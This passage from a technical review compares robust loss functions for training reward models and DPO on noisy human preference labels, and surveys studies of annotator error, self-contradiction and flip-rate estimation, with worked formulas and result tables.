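| Huberised logistic | Yes | Stays at the cap | None | Can fall to guessing |
| Unhinged | Yes | Always the same | None | No worse than on clean labels |
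| Robit | No | Falls to zero | None | No guarantee |
| Partially Huberised | No | Falls to zero | 1 + log τ | Limited increase in loss |

Earlier work on classifiers had already separated heavy tails from an upper limit. After several losses with heavy-tailed links, including t-logistic regression in 2010, Amid, Warmuth and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Bi-Tempered Logistic Loss Based on Bregman Divergences*, introduced a loss with two adjustable "temperatures". They replace the logarithm with

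log_t(x) = (x^(1−t) − 1)/(1 − t),

which becomes the ordinary logarithm as t approaches 1, and replace the exponential function with the inverse of this one. The first temperature, t₁, applies to the logarithm in the loss. Below 1, it limits the loss to at most 1/(1 − t₁), or 1.25 when t₁ = 0.2. The second, t₂, applies to the curve that turns scores into probabilities and makes its tail heavier when above 1. In the tail, t₂ = 1 + 1/ν corresponds to a robit link with ν degrees of freedom, so t₂ = 2 matches the Cauchy link. A robit model is therefore similar to using the second control alone.

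In a small two-dimensional example, the heavy tail was enough to handle wrong labels near the boundary between the classes, and the upper limit was enough to handle those far from it. Random flips occur in both places, and Amid and colleagues used both controls to handle them. With 40% label noise, the combined loss reached 98.56% accuracy on MNIST and 62.55% on the hundred-class CIFAR-100, compared with 97.64% and 53.17% for the logistic loss.

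### How much depends on the linear model

Long and Servedio's theorem concerns the worst case for linear models. In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) attribute the failure to the model rather than the loss. When they trained other kinds of model, such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, with convex losses on the same data, those models learned the best possible predictions at any flip rate.

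A model that could choose the margin of each of the four comparisons separately would set them all to 2.2 and rank every comparison correctly, even with the ordinary logistic loss. A linear model cannot do this, because raising the penalizers' margins also raises the margin of the large-margin comparison. The theorem is therefore most relevant to a reward model in which only a linear layer is trained on top of a frozen network. Menon and colleagues also expect less extreme failures in practice, because models are often nonlinear and data is often more benign. Their guarantee assumes that every label has the same chance of being flipped. Careless or biased annotators may violate this assumption.

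However, a flexible network can also fit individual flipped labels. Hu and Ma (2026) report in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* that this happens even with robust losses. On CIFAR-100, networks trained with two well-known robust losses gained accuracy quickly at first, then levelled off or got worse at several noise settings as they gradually learned the wrong labels.

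### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, brought redescending losses to preference training for language models. They calculated how a small share of flipped labels changes the result of DPO and four of its variants, including two that use an assumed flip rate. As the model contradicts a flipped label more strongly, the label's influence approaches a nonzero constant under four of these losses and has no limit under the fifth, IPO, so none of them redescends. Their own loss, Hölder-DPO, redescends if the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities are bounded. They did not examine the robit loss, whose pull also falls to zero.

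For each comparison, Hölder-DPO minimises

γp^(1+γ) − (1+γ)p^γ,

where p is again the model's probability for the recorded label and γ controls how strongly the method discounts unlikely labels. Differentiating gives a pull of γ(1+γ)p^γ(1−p)². With the default γ = 2, the loss is 2p³ − 3p², which always lies between −1 and 0. The losses for a label and its opposite then add up to exactly −1. This is the constant sum that van Rooyen and colleagues require, so at γ = 2 random flips at any rate below one half do not change which model is best, given unlimited data. The unhinged loss has the same property, but here the pull depends on the margin.

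Fujisawa and colleagues also use the trained model to find wrong labels. They estimate the flip rate from the model's probabilities and flag that share of the comparisons, starting with the least probable. They tested this on film-review continuations written by GPT2-large, a small language model from 2019, using 10,000 comparisons. Hölder-DPO earned the highest average reward at every flip rate from 10% to 40%. Its estimate of the flip rate was accurate up to 20% and then too low. The table gives results when the true rate was 40%; the last column follows from the two before it:

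| γ | Average reward | Estimated flip rate | Flagged labels that were flipped | Flipped labels that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

At the default setting, most flagged labels were wrong, but the method missed nearly half of the flipped labels. A setting of 6 works better here, but a developer who does not know the flip rate could not tell that from the estimates.

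The advantage also appeared in larger models. When 40% of the labels in a multilingual dialogue data set were flipped, GPT-4 preferred a 12-billion-parameter model's answers to the reference answers 64.7% of the time after training with Hölder-DPO, compared with 60.2% after ordinary DPO. In Anthropic's public data on helpful and harmless answers, with no added flips, Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25% of labels were wrong. Removing the flagged comparisons improved every training method tested. Ordinary DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the original data, so the main benefit may come from finding suspicious labels rather than from the loss used in the final training.

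### The case for keeping the influence

The case against redescending losses is that the model may be the one that is wrong. The table shows the pull of a contradicted label as a multiple of its pull at a margin of zero, where the model is undecided:

| Loss | Margin −2 | Margin −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Huberised, λ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Robit, ν = 1 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Partially Huberised, τ = 2 | 0.42 | 0.027 |
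| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.18 | 0.0007 |

Suppose a reward model has learned to prefer confident, detailed medical answers, and a few careful readers mark down one that recommends a dangerous dose. If the model scores that answer 5 points higher than the safe one, each of their labels has twice the influence of a comparison whose two answers the model scores equally under the ordinary loss. Under the partially Huberised loss, it takes about 38 such labels to match one equally scored comparison, and under Hölder-DPO about 1,400. Under both of these losses, the labels that could correct a serious mistake have the least effect. Long and Servedio make a related point about why the unhinged loss fails. Raising the margin of an example that the model already classifies correctly does not improve accuracy, and AdaBoost, the best-known boosting method, depends on giving extra weight to misclassified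 examples.

Fujisawa and colleagues rule this situation out by assumption. Their method for finding wrong labels requires that the model can represent the true preferences exactly and that, when it is close to them, it gives flipped labels almost no probability. The first condition fails if the model has a systematic blind spot, and the second fails on close calls.

Discounting contradicted labels can also slow learning at the start of training. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, so an untrained network gives the correct class a probability of about 1%. With τ = 10, the partially Huberised loss treats the label as strongly contradicted and reduces its gradient to about a tenth of what the ordinary loss would give. In the replication, accuracy on clean data fell from 75.4% to 60.6%. With 40% wrong labels, accuracy was still slightly lower than with the ordinary loss, at 43.1% against 45.8%.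 Raising τ to 50 restored the accuracy on clean data and raised accuracy with 40% wrong labels to 49.1%.

Preference training starts from a better position because DPO initially gives every pair a margin of zero, so both labels have a probability of one half and neither is discounted. The danger comes later, when the model has learned its first rough patterns and labels that contradict them begin to lose influence. Training with the ordinary loss first does not remove this danger, because labels that would correct the model's mistakes from that stage are then discounted.

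The most difficult objection is that random label noise can look the same as real disagreement between people. If everyone prefers A to B but 40% of the labels are flipped at random, the labels split 60–40, just as they would if 40% of people preferred B. A loss whose best fit is unaffected by random flips must therefore ignore a real 40% minority. Hölder-DPO with γ = 2 does this, and without regularisation it widens the score gap without limit in both cases. The ordinary loss fits the split with a gap of 0.4. The robit loss also fits it, with a gap of 0.32 for the Cauchy link, and discounts a minority only when other comparisons lead the model to predict near-unanimity.

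Fujisawa and colleagues inspected the comparisons that Hölder-DPO removed from Anthropic's data and found many harmful or unethical requests that a model should refuse. In these comparisons, both answers provided information and the rankings were inconsistent. Annotators choosing between two unacceptable answers may have clicked carelessly, but they may also have disagreed about which one was less harmful. Deleting all these comparisons as mistakes would leave a reward model with less evidence about harmful requests, even if its average win rate improved.

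## What errors human preference data contain

The methods compared so far assume different kinds of error. Long and Servedio's theorem concerns labels that flip at random, with the same probability on every comparison. The Student-t model assumes that some judgements are much less precise than others. Researchers have studied what annotators get wrong by looking for labels that a model cannot predict and for people who answer the same question differently the second time.

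### Labels that a model contradicts

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the share of noisy labels in five public datasets:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
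| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public data on helpful and harmless answers, and SHP infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, an open-source program that compares each label with the prediction of a classifier not trained on it. If the labels are "good" and "bad", Cleanlab's usual rule takes the average probability of "good" that the classifier gives to examples labelled good. An example labelled bad counts as a likely error if its probability of "good" is above that average.

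A flag therefore means the classifier predicts a different label with high confidence. The annotator may have made a mistake or hold a minority opinion, or the classifier may be wrong.

The HH-RLHF figure also seems to count some correct labels as errors. Its 321,600 samples are about twice the number of comparisons in the training data, so Pan and colleagues seem to have checked single answers, labelled good if they won their comparison and bad if they lost. A good answer that lost to an even better one would then look mislabelled. Suppose that annotators never make mistakes and that the two answers in each pair are independent draws from the same distribution of quality. An answer that is better than a share u of all answers wins with probability u. Even a classifier given the exact value of u would predict the wrong result with probability u or 1 − u, whichever is smaller, which averages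 1/4 over all answers. Cleanlab's usual rule flags only the more confident disagreements, but it would still count one in nine of these correct labels as an error.

HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF contain ratings of individual answers, which do not depend on a rival answer. Part of the gap between 3.6% and 39.0% may therefore come from the type of label rather than from how careful the annotators were.

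Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, checked whole comparisons instead. They trained a reward model on all the human labels and then reversed every label with a negative margin. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. To see whether the new labels were better, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on each version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged its answers to 4,000 prompts against those of the same model before DPO:

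| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Relabelled | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With 4,000 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The gain on HH-RLHF is much larger than that, but the gain on TL;DR could be due to chance. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that relabelling corrected more errors than it introduced.

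However, relabelling could help even if no label was a mistake. If people's genuine preferences split 75–25 on every pair, a perfect reward model would contradict a quarter of the labels. Reversing those labels would replace the minority's votes with the majority's, and a judge who shared the majority's taste would prefer the result.

The relabelled data also served as the ground truth for RLTHF, a method for reducing human work. GPT-4o labels all the comparisons, a reward model trains on those labels, and people relabel some of the comparisons with low margins. With human labels for only 6–7% of the data, the final models reached win rates of 58.1% on HH-RLHF and 62.3% on TL;DR, higher than models trained with human labels for all the data. But the "human" labels in this experiment already included the first reward model's corrections, so the result is weaker evidence of agreement with people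 than it seems.

*Skywork-Reward-V2*, by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), applies similar checks on a much larger scale. The researchers collected 40 million public comparisons and kept 26 million after checks by people, language models and reward models. When they added back some of the discarded comparisons with the labels reversed, the average score of an 8-billion-parameter reward model on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. This suggests that many of those labels were wrong, although the researchers caution that not all the discarded comparisons are incorrect. Language models supplied many of the original labels, so the discarded 35% is not an estimate of human error.

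A smaller experiment in the same work says more about why people make mistakes. Annotators checked comparisons under three sets of conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each result. The model's average score before this step was 71.0:

| What annotators had | Average score afterwards |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also notes on what a good answer needed | 72.1 |
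| Also search engines, AI assistants and a full protocol | 74.2 |

The annotators worked on different subsets of the data, which could account for differences of up to 0.6 points. The gain from the full protocol is larger than that, so some wrong labels seem to come from annotators who lack the means to check an answer rather than from carelessness.

### People who contradict themselves

Asking the same person twice tests a label without relying on a model's prediction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for contradictions in two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rate a model's answers, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a prompt is. The researchers found pairs of similar items that the same person had rated and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences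 for a single annotator.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference, all pairs | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. If only 19.9% of pairs differ by 15 points or more, those pairs must differ by at least 59 points on average for the overall average to reach 23.7. But in the 44 inconsistent cases where the prompt and answer were exactly the same, the average difference was 35. The PRISM rate is therefore best treated as a rough estimate.

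The PluriHarms rate includes some differences that should be there, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged that one prompt really was more harmful in four of the only seven pairs. In the other three pairs, the prompts had the same meaning in different words, yet 16.7% of the repeated ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. On the four pairs with a real difference, annotators rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases. Those cases would become flipped labels if a developer turned the ratings into comparisons.

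Some people contradicted their own ratings of identical text. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. Ghafouri and colleagues call the first case a non-attitude, a response with no opinion behind it, and the second a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind. Of the 44 cases, they classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as failures of measurement (such as misreading the task) and one as a genuine but unsettled opinion. They report that every contradiction about generic content was a non-attitude, but this follows largely from their definition of a non-attitude, which refers to content that gives no basis for an opinion.

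A person's rating of an answer can change without changing which answer they prefer. If their ratings vary by 15 points, two answers rated 90 and 30 keep their order, but two answers rated 60 and 55 may not. Moderate instability therefore mainly affects close pairs, while swings of 90 or 100 points can reverse even clear preferences.

In PluriHarms, annotators with above-median inconsistency also rated harm 13 points lower on average than the others, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that standard noise models are poorly suited to this kind of systematic difference. But the scale's upper limit could explain some of the difference, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves.

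### What repeated labels add

Suppose that 70% of the labels for a pair favour answer A. At least three explanations are possible:

- **Split opinion:** 70% of people prefer A, 30% prefer B, and everyone reports their own preference correctly.
- **Flipped labels:** everyone prefers A, but 30% of labels are wrong at random.
- **A close call:** everyone finds the answers almost equally good and picks A 70% of the time.

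The table gives what a developer would observe in each case:

| Explanation | A label favours A | Two people give the same label | One person gives the same label twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split opinion | 70% | 58% | 100% |
| Flipped labels | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Close call | 70% | 58% | 58% |

The 58% is the chance that two independent labels both favour A or both favour B, 0.7² + 0.3². With one label per pair and no information about who gave it, all three explanations assign the same probability to the data, so no loss function can distinguish them. Collecting more such pairs would not help, and adding annotators for each pair would only make the estimate of 70% more precise.

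Repeating the question to the same person separates split opinion from the other two. If ten people label the pair twice and all ten repeat their first answer, the result has a probability of only 0.4% under flipped labels. Repeats can also measure a mixture of disagreement and error. If a share q of people prefer A and a share ε of labels are flipped, then

share of labels for A = q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε,

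share of repeated labels that match = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε).

If 70% of labels favour A and 82% of repeats match, the second equation gives ε = 10% (taking the solution below one half), and the first then gives q = 75%.

Separating flipped labels from close calls requires a different check, such as asking people to compare a correct answer with a garbled copy of it. A wrong label on that pair is very unlikely to be a close call. Repeating a comparison also misses any mistake that a person makes both times. Someone who doesn't know that a dose is dangerous will probably choose the same answer again, as will someone who always picks the longer answer. People may also remember their first choice and repeat it.

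### Estimating each annotator's reliability

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommend using repeated labels to check annotators. In their model, an annotator judges each pair of responses carefully with probability η and otherwise guesses. If a share p of people prefer response A, the annotator chooses A with probability ηp + (1 − η)/2.

The usual check is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. If the expert prefers A with probability p_e, the two labels agree with probability

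1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2).

On a pair where p and p_e are both 0.6, an annotator who is careful 95% of the time agrees with the expert in 51.9% of cases, and one who is careful 80% of the time agrees in 51.6%. Many real pairs are this close, so agreement with an expert is a weak measure of how careful an annotator is. For three of the four datasets they examined, Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that assessing each annotator reliably would take about 100 to 500 checks, even under favourable assumptions. The fourth needed far fewer because its preferences were mostly clear.

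When the same annotator labels a pair twice, the labels match with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ measures how often careful judgements change. With δ = 0, the two annotators match their own labels 97.5% and 90% of the time, which is much easier to tell apart. However, repeats reveal only the product η(1 − δ). An annotator who is careful 80% of the time and never changes a considered opinion looks the same as one who is always careful but has δ = 0.2. Liu, Wang and colleagues expect δ to be small, but the contradictions in PRISM and PluriHarms suggest that it may be large for some questions.

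Another approach estimates reliability while fitting the scores. In CrowdBT, which Chen and colleagues published in 2013, annotator j reports the preferred answer with probability c_j and the other with probability 1 − c_j. If L is the logistic function and d is A's score minus B's, the label favours A with probability

c_j·L(d) + (1 − c_j)·L(−d).

Labels from an annotator with c_j = 1/2 have no effect on the scores. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, object that such models treat differences between annotators as random errors, when those differences may reflect personal tastes. An annotator with unusual but consistent preferences would then look unreliable.

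Their own model gives each person a separate score for each answer:

score of answer a for person j = t(a) + v₁(a)·w₁(j) + v₂(a)·w₂(j) + …

Here t(a) is the consensus score, each v measures some quality of the answer, such as caution, and each w measures how much the person values that quality. If a person prefers the more cautious answer on many prompts, the model can attribute those choices to taste instead of error. Similar comparisons then serve as approximate repeats, so the method can work with one label per pair if the data include who gave each label.

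### A variance for each answer

People may also disagree more about some answers than about others. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict the average r and standard deviation s of an answer's utility. They use Thurstone's probit formula, which divides the gap between two answers' average utilities by their combined standard deviation.

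The Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by reducing the score gap. The variance model can instead keep a large gap and increase the variance. Comparisons alone cannot distinguish a small gap from a large gap with more noise, because they determine the gap only relative to the noise. For a single pair, an 84% preference for one response fits a gap of 1 or 3 equally well if the combined standard deviation equals the gap.

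Fang and colleagues solve this by adding labels that say whether an answer is above a low quality threshold τ₁ and a high one τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which the cumulative normal curve equals the shares of judgements above each threshold. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people place an answer above the low threshold and 16% place it above the high one, then r = 0.5 and s = 0.5. If the shares for a second answer are 69% and 31%, r is still 0.5 but s is 1, so opinions of that answer are twice as spread out.

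Without the threshold labels, the variance model performed about as well as Bradley–Terry. Adding them raised the RewardBench accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on one dataset from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. The labels came from another reward model or a DeepSeek language model, so part of the gain may come from what those models had learned about answer quality.

### Flips, difficult pairs and differences between people

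Some errors in preference data look like random flips that are equally likely on obvious and difficult comparisons. For example, one PRISM annotator gave an answer that merely repeated the prompt a score of 1 on one occasion and 47 on another. But a uniform flip rate cannot explain why contradictions vary with wording and content, or why search engines and other tools seem to improve labels, since these tools don't prevent careless clicks.

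The evidence better fits errors that depend on the pair. Pan and colleagues also argue that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement, although a single noise rate for each dataset cannot test this. If annotators disagree only because two answers are nearly equal, the Bradley–Terry model already allows for it. A false answer that sounds convincing is a more serious problem. If 60% of annotators believe it, most of the labels are wrong, and a robust loss may discount the correct minority. Changing the loss could not correct such labels, but giving annotators better ways to check answers could.

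Noise levels probably vary between people too. Ghafouri and colleagues found that typical annotators were often inconsistent, not just a few careless ones. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the variation, so a developer could not easily screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

Variation between people does not by itself produce Student-t errors. Suppose that an annotator's errors are normal with precision u. When A's score exceeds B's by d, the annotator chooses B with probability Φ(−d√u). Averaging this over annotators gives the robit link only if u follows the gamma distribution in the mixture described earlier. The table gives the average probability of choosing the lower-scored answer for three groups of annotators:

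| Annotators | Gap of 3 | Gap of 10 | Gap of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-distributed precision, ν = 3 | 2.9% | 0.11% | 0.014% |
| 90% with precision 1.1, 10% with precision 0.1 | 1.8% | 0.008% | Less than 1 in a billion |
| 90% with precision 1, 10% who always guess | 5.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

All three groups contain some unreliable people, but only the first produces Student-t tails. In the second group, errors almost disappear at large gaps because everyone has some precision. In the third, the error rate never falls below 5%, much as if some labels were flipped at random. The choice between these models therefore depends on how many annotators have precision close to zero, and a median or average rate of inconsistency is not enough to determine that number.

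Neither Ghafouri and colleagues nor Liu, Wang and colleagues test whether precision follows a gamma distribution. Simpson and Gurevych use gamma distributions for the scale of the utilities, not for the precision of each person's errors. A direct test would require many labels from each of many annotators, including labels for obvious comparisons.

Even if the gamma assumption held, a robit loss would leave out useful information. It treats each label as having its own independent precision, but much of that precision is shared across labels from the same person. If an annotator has chosen the clearly worse answer ten times, a model that estimates each annotator's reliability also discounts their eleventh label, while the robit loss weights that label only by its own margin.

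## Modelling wrong labels directly, and tests on trained models

Under a robit loss, a careless click counts as a very large error of judgement, even though the person who clicked may have judged both answers correctly. A more direct approach keeps the Bradley–Terry model for the judgement and adds a separate probability that the label was recorded incorrectly.

### The flip mixture

Let ε be the flip rate and let σ(m) be the logistic function of the margin (for ratings, σ stood for a scale). A recorded label can arise in two ways. The person may have preferred the answer that the label favours and recorded it correctly, which has probability (1 − ε)σ(m). Or the person may have preferred the other answer and a slip reversed the label, which has probability ε(1 − σ(m)). Adding the two gives

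P = (1 − ε)σ(m) + ε(1 − σ(m)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m).

Training minimises −log P. The formula is the same as CrowdBT's if all annotators share one reliability, 1 − ε.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this model in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), where they trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's comparisons of short video clips. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Half of random answers are wrong, so this is the flip mixture with ε = 0.05. They reasoned that people keep making some mistakes however large the difference between two clips. Under a heavy-tailed link, mistakes instead keep getting rarer as the difference grows.

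The pull of a label is

(1 − 2ε)·σ(m)·(1 − σ(m)) / P.

Bayes' rule explains the size of the pull. With ε = 0.1 and a margin of −5, a correct label has probability 0.9 × 0.0067 = 0.006, and a flipped one has probability 0.1 × 0.9933 = 0.099, so the label is 94% likely to be flipped. If it is correct, it should pull with its ordinary strength of 0.99. If it is flipped, it is weak evidence for the answer the model already prefers. Averaging the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, gives a pull of 0.05.

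With ε = 0.1, the pull peaks at 0.5 at a margin of −1.1, then falls roughly like exp(−|m|), much faster than under a robit link. The loss is also bounded above by log(1/ε), which is 2.3 here. With 10% of labels flipped, it withstands Long and Servedio's four comparisons for the same reason as the partially Huberised loss.

Like other redescending losses, the flip mixture is not convex, and it reduces the influence of labels that could correct a mistaken model. It takes about eight labels at a margin of −5 to match the influence of one label on an equally scored pair, compared with 38 under the partially Huberised loss with τ = 2.

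### Smoothing and the unbiased correction

Two other losses use an assumed flip rate without discounting suspicious labels. Write ℓ(m) for the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Label smoothing treats every label as 1 − ε certain:

(1 − ε)·ℓ(m) + ε·ℓ(−m).

Eric Mitchell proposed this loss for DPO in 2023. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show that it is an upper bound on the flip mixture's loss. They propose subtracting the second term instead:

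[(1 − ε)·ℓ(m) − ε·ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

If labels flip at rate ε, the average of the corrected loss over the flips equals the ordinary loss on clean labels, which makes the corrected loss unbiased. The same correction works for reward models.

Both formulas become simpler because ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m. Smoothing becomes ℓ(m) + εm, which adds a penalty on large margins. The unbiased correction becomes ℓ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε), which adds a reward for them instead. This reward is a small multiple of the unhinged loss, a linear loss whose minimizer does not change when labels are flipped at random.

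The table gives the pull of one label with ε = 0.1. A negative number means that the label pushes its own margin down:

| Loss | m = −5 | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| Smoothing | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.40 | −0.093 |
| Unbiased correction | 1.12 | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.132 |
| Flip mixture | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.006 |

The unbiased correction gives a strongly contradicted label more influence than the ordinary loss does. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that a flipped label then pushes the model harder in the wrong direction. Their method corrects the average over many labels, whereas the flip mixture is meant to give individual bad labels little influence.

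Suppose everyone prefers A to B, the model already scores A 5 points higher, and one label in ten is flipped. Under the ordinary loss, the nine correct labels pull the gap up by a total of 0.06 and the flipped one pulls it down by 0.99, so the gap shrinks. Under the unbiased correction, the nine pull it up by 1.19 and the flipped one pulls it down by 1.12, leaving a net upward pull of 0.07, the same as ten correct labels would give under the ordinary loss. Under the flip mixture, the upward and downward pulls are both about 0.05.

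Correcting the average works when each flipped label shares its parameters with many correct ones, as in a linear model with plenty of data. It helps little if a large network can fit each label separately, because correct labels then don't offset the flipped ones. The corrected loss also has no lower limit when every pair has one label, since it keeps falling as all the margins grow. *Provably Robust DPO* avoids this in its theory by bounding the parameters.

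Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also prove that, for a simple class of policies and a known flip rate ε, their method needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times at 40%.

They object that the flip mixture and smoothing are both biased, because neither loss averages to the clean one. For the flip mixture, this does not make the scores wrong. If a share q of the labels for a pair favour A, the best-fitting probability that a person prefers A is

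(q − ε)/(1 − 2ε),

which is the true share if ε is correct. The unbiased correction has the same best fit for a single pair.

Smoothing moves the fit the other way, so it can limit overconfidence but does not undo the effect of flips. Its best fit is ε + (1 − 2ε)q, which is what the ordinary loss would give if another share ε of the labels were wrong. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 on data with 10% flips is equivalent, on average, to using the ordinary loss on data with 18% flips. Smoothing still misranks half of Long and Servedio's comparisons.

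### Misjudging the flip rate

Estimates of the flip rate vary so widely that a developer can easily assume the wrong ε. The table shows how an assumed ε changes the fitted score gap when 70% of labels favour one answer:

| Assumed ε | Flip mixture or unbiased correction | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | No limit | 0.32 |

If 30% of people really prefer the other answer, every row after the first is wrong. The flip mixture with ε = 0.3 treats the whole minority as labelling errors, and smoothing underestimates the size of the majority. All three losses still rank the answers correctly.

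Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, argue that overestimating ε is harmless. Their loss is

−log[(exp(m) + a)/(exp(m) + 1)], with a = ε/(1 − ε).

Multiplying the fraction by 1 − ε gives exactly P, so this loss differs from the flip mixture's only by a constant. Despite its name, it is not a version of the 2024 correction. They prove that the best fit is the same for any assumed ε at or above the true rate, but they assume that every true preference is certain. The best score gap for a clear-cut pair is then already unlimited, so assuming too many flips cannot widen it. When people disagree or a comparison is close, overestimating ε does change the scores, as the table shows.

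Overestimating ε is riskier with the unbiased correction than with the flip mixture. Once ε exceeds the share of labels for the less popular answer, the correction's loss falls without limit as the reward gap grows. A model can then offset mistakes on difficult pairs by widening the gap on easy ones. The flip mixture's loss levels off, so widening the gap on an easy pair soon reduces it very little.

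A developer can choose ε by testing several values on held-out comparisons, as Ray Chowdhury and colleagues did with Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. They tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the lowest gave the best accuracy. Held-out labels contain the same kinds of error, though, so a developer would measure careless clicks more directly by using comparisons with an obvious answer.

### Flip rates that vary by pair

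A single ε suits careless clicks, but people also make more mistakes on long or confusing answers. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives each comparison its own ε in the flip mixture. A logistic regression predicts this ε from the two answers' lengths, scores and log-probabilities under the language model, using the average and absolute difference of each. After a warm-up period that lets the regression learn from the language model's early predictions, training alternates between the two.

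When ε is 0.5, a label carries no information and its pull is zero. Above 0.5, the pull changes sign, so the label counts as evidence for the other answer. The method can therefore correct a label rather than just ignore it. However, replacing ε with 1 − ε and reversing the preference leaves P unchanged, so the labels alone are not enough to distinguish a preference for A with few flips from a preference for B with many.

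Flipped labels and real disagreement also look the same in the labels, so the method depends on the regression being simple enough to rule out most of these alternatives. The proof that the regression converges assumes that the preference model is already accurate, which is what training is supposed to achieve.

Xu and colleagues tested the method with DPO on synthetic flips. They initialised a random logistic model on the same kinds of feature, adjusted it to reach a chosen flip rate, and reversed every label whose flip probability was above 0.8. The method's own regression could use only the length features in these tests. The table gives accuracy on UltraFeedback comparisons without added flips, after training with 40% of labels reversed:

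| Loss | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 51.9% | 65.0% |
| Smoothing | 53.9% | 65.7% |
| Unbiased correction | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Flip rate varies by pair | 70.8% | 78.9% |

The gain is very large, but the test favours the method. Labels flip whenever the features cross a threshold, so a regression on some of those features can learn which labels to reverse. The smaller model's accuracy on UltraFeedback was higher with 40% flips than with 10%. Its answers improved less than its accuracy, with a win rate against the starting model of 69.8%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary DPO. Without added flips, the two methods' win rates were almost identical.

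Real errors may also depend on things these features cannot express. For example, annotators may tend to choose the longer answer even when it is worse. This bias causes mistakes only when the shorter answer is better, but the features record how much the lengths differ, not which answer is longer. A regression on them would therefore assign the same flip rate whether or not the bias affects a pair.

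### Comparing the losses on language models

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they trained reward models with all four losses on the same labels. A language model generated 20 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the highest-scoring one, and GPT-5 compared it with the language model's default answer. The table gives the share of comparisons that the chosen answer won, for reward models based on Llama-3.2-3B. HH is the HH-RLHF data, and the added flips are uniformly random:

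| Loss | HH, none added | HH, 40% flipped | TL;DR, none added | TL;DR, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.0% | 69.7% | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| Smoothing | 80.7% | 70.1% | 80.8% | 69.9% |
| Unbiased correction | 79.9% | 72.4% | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| Flip mixture | 81.4% | 72.6% | 82.8% | 77.5% |

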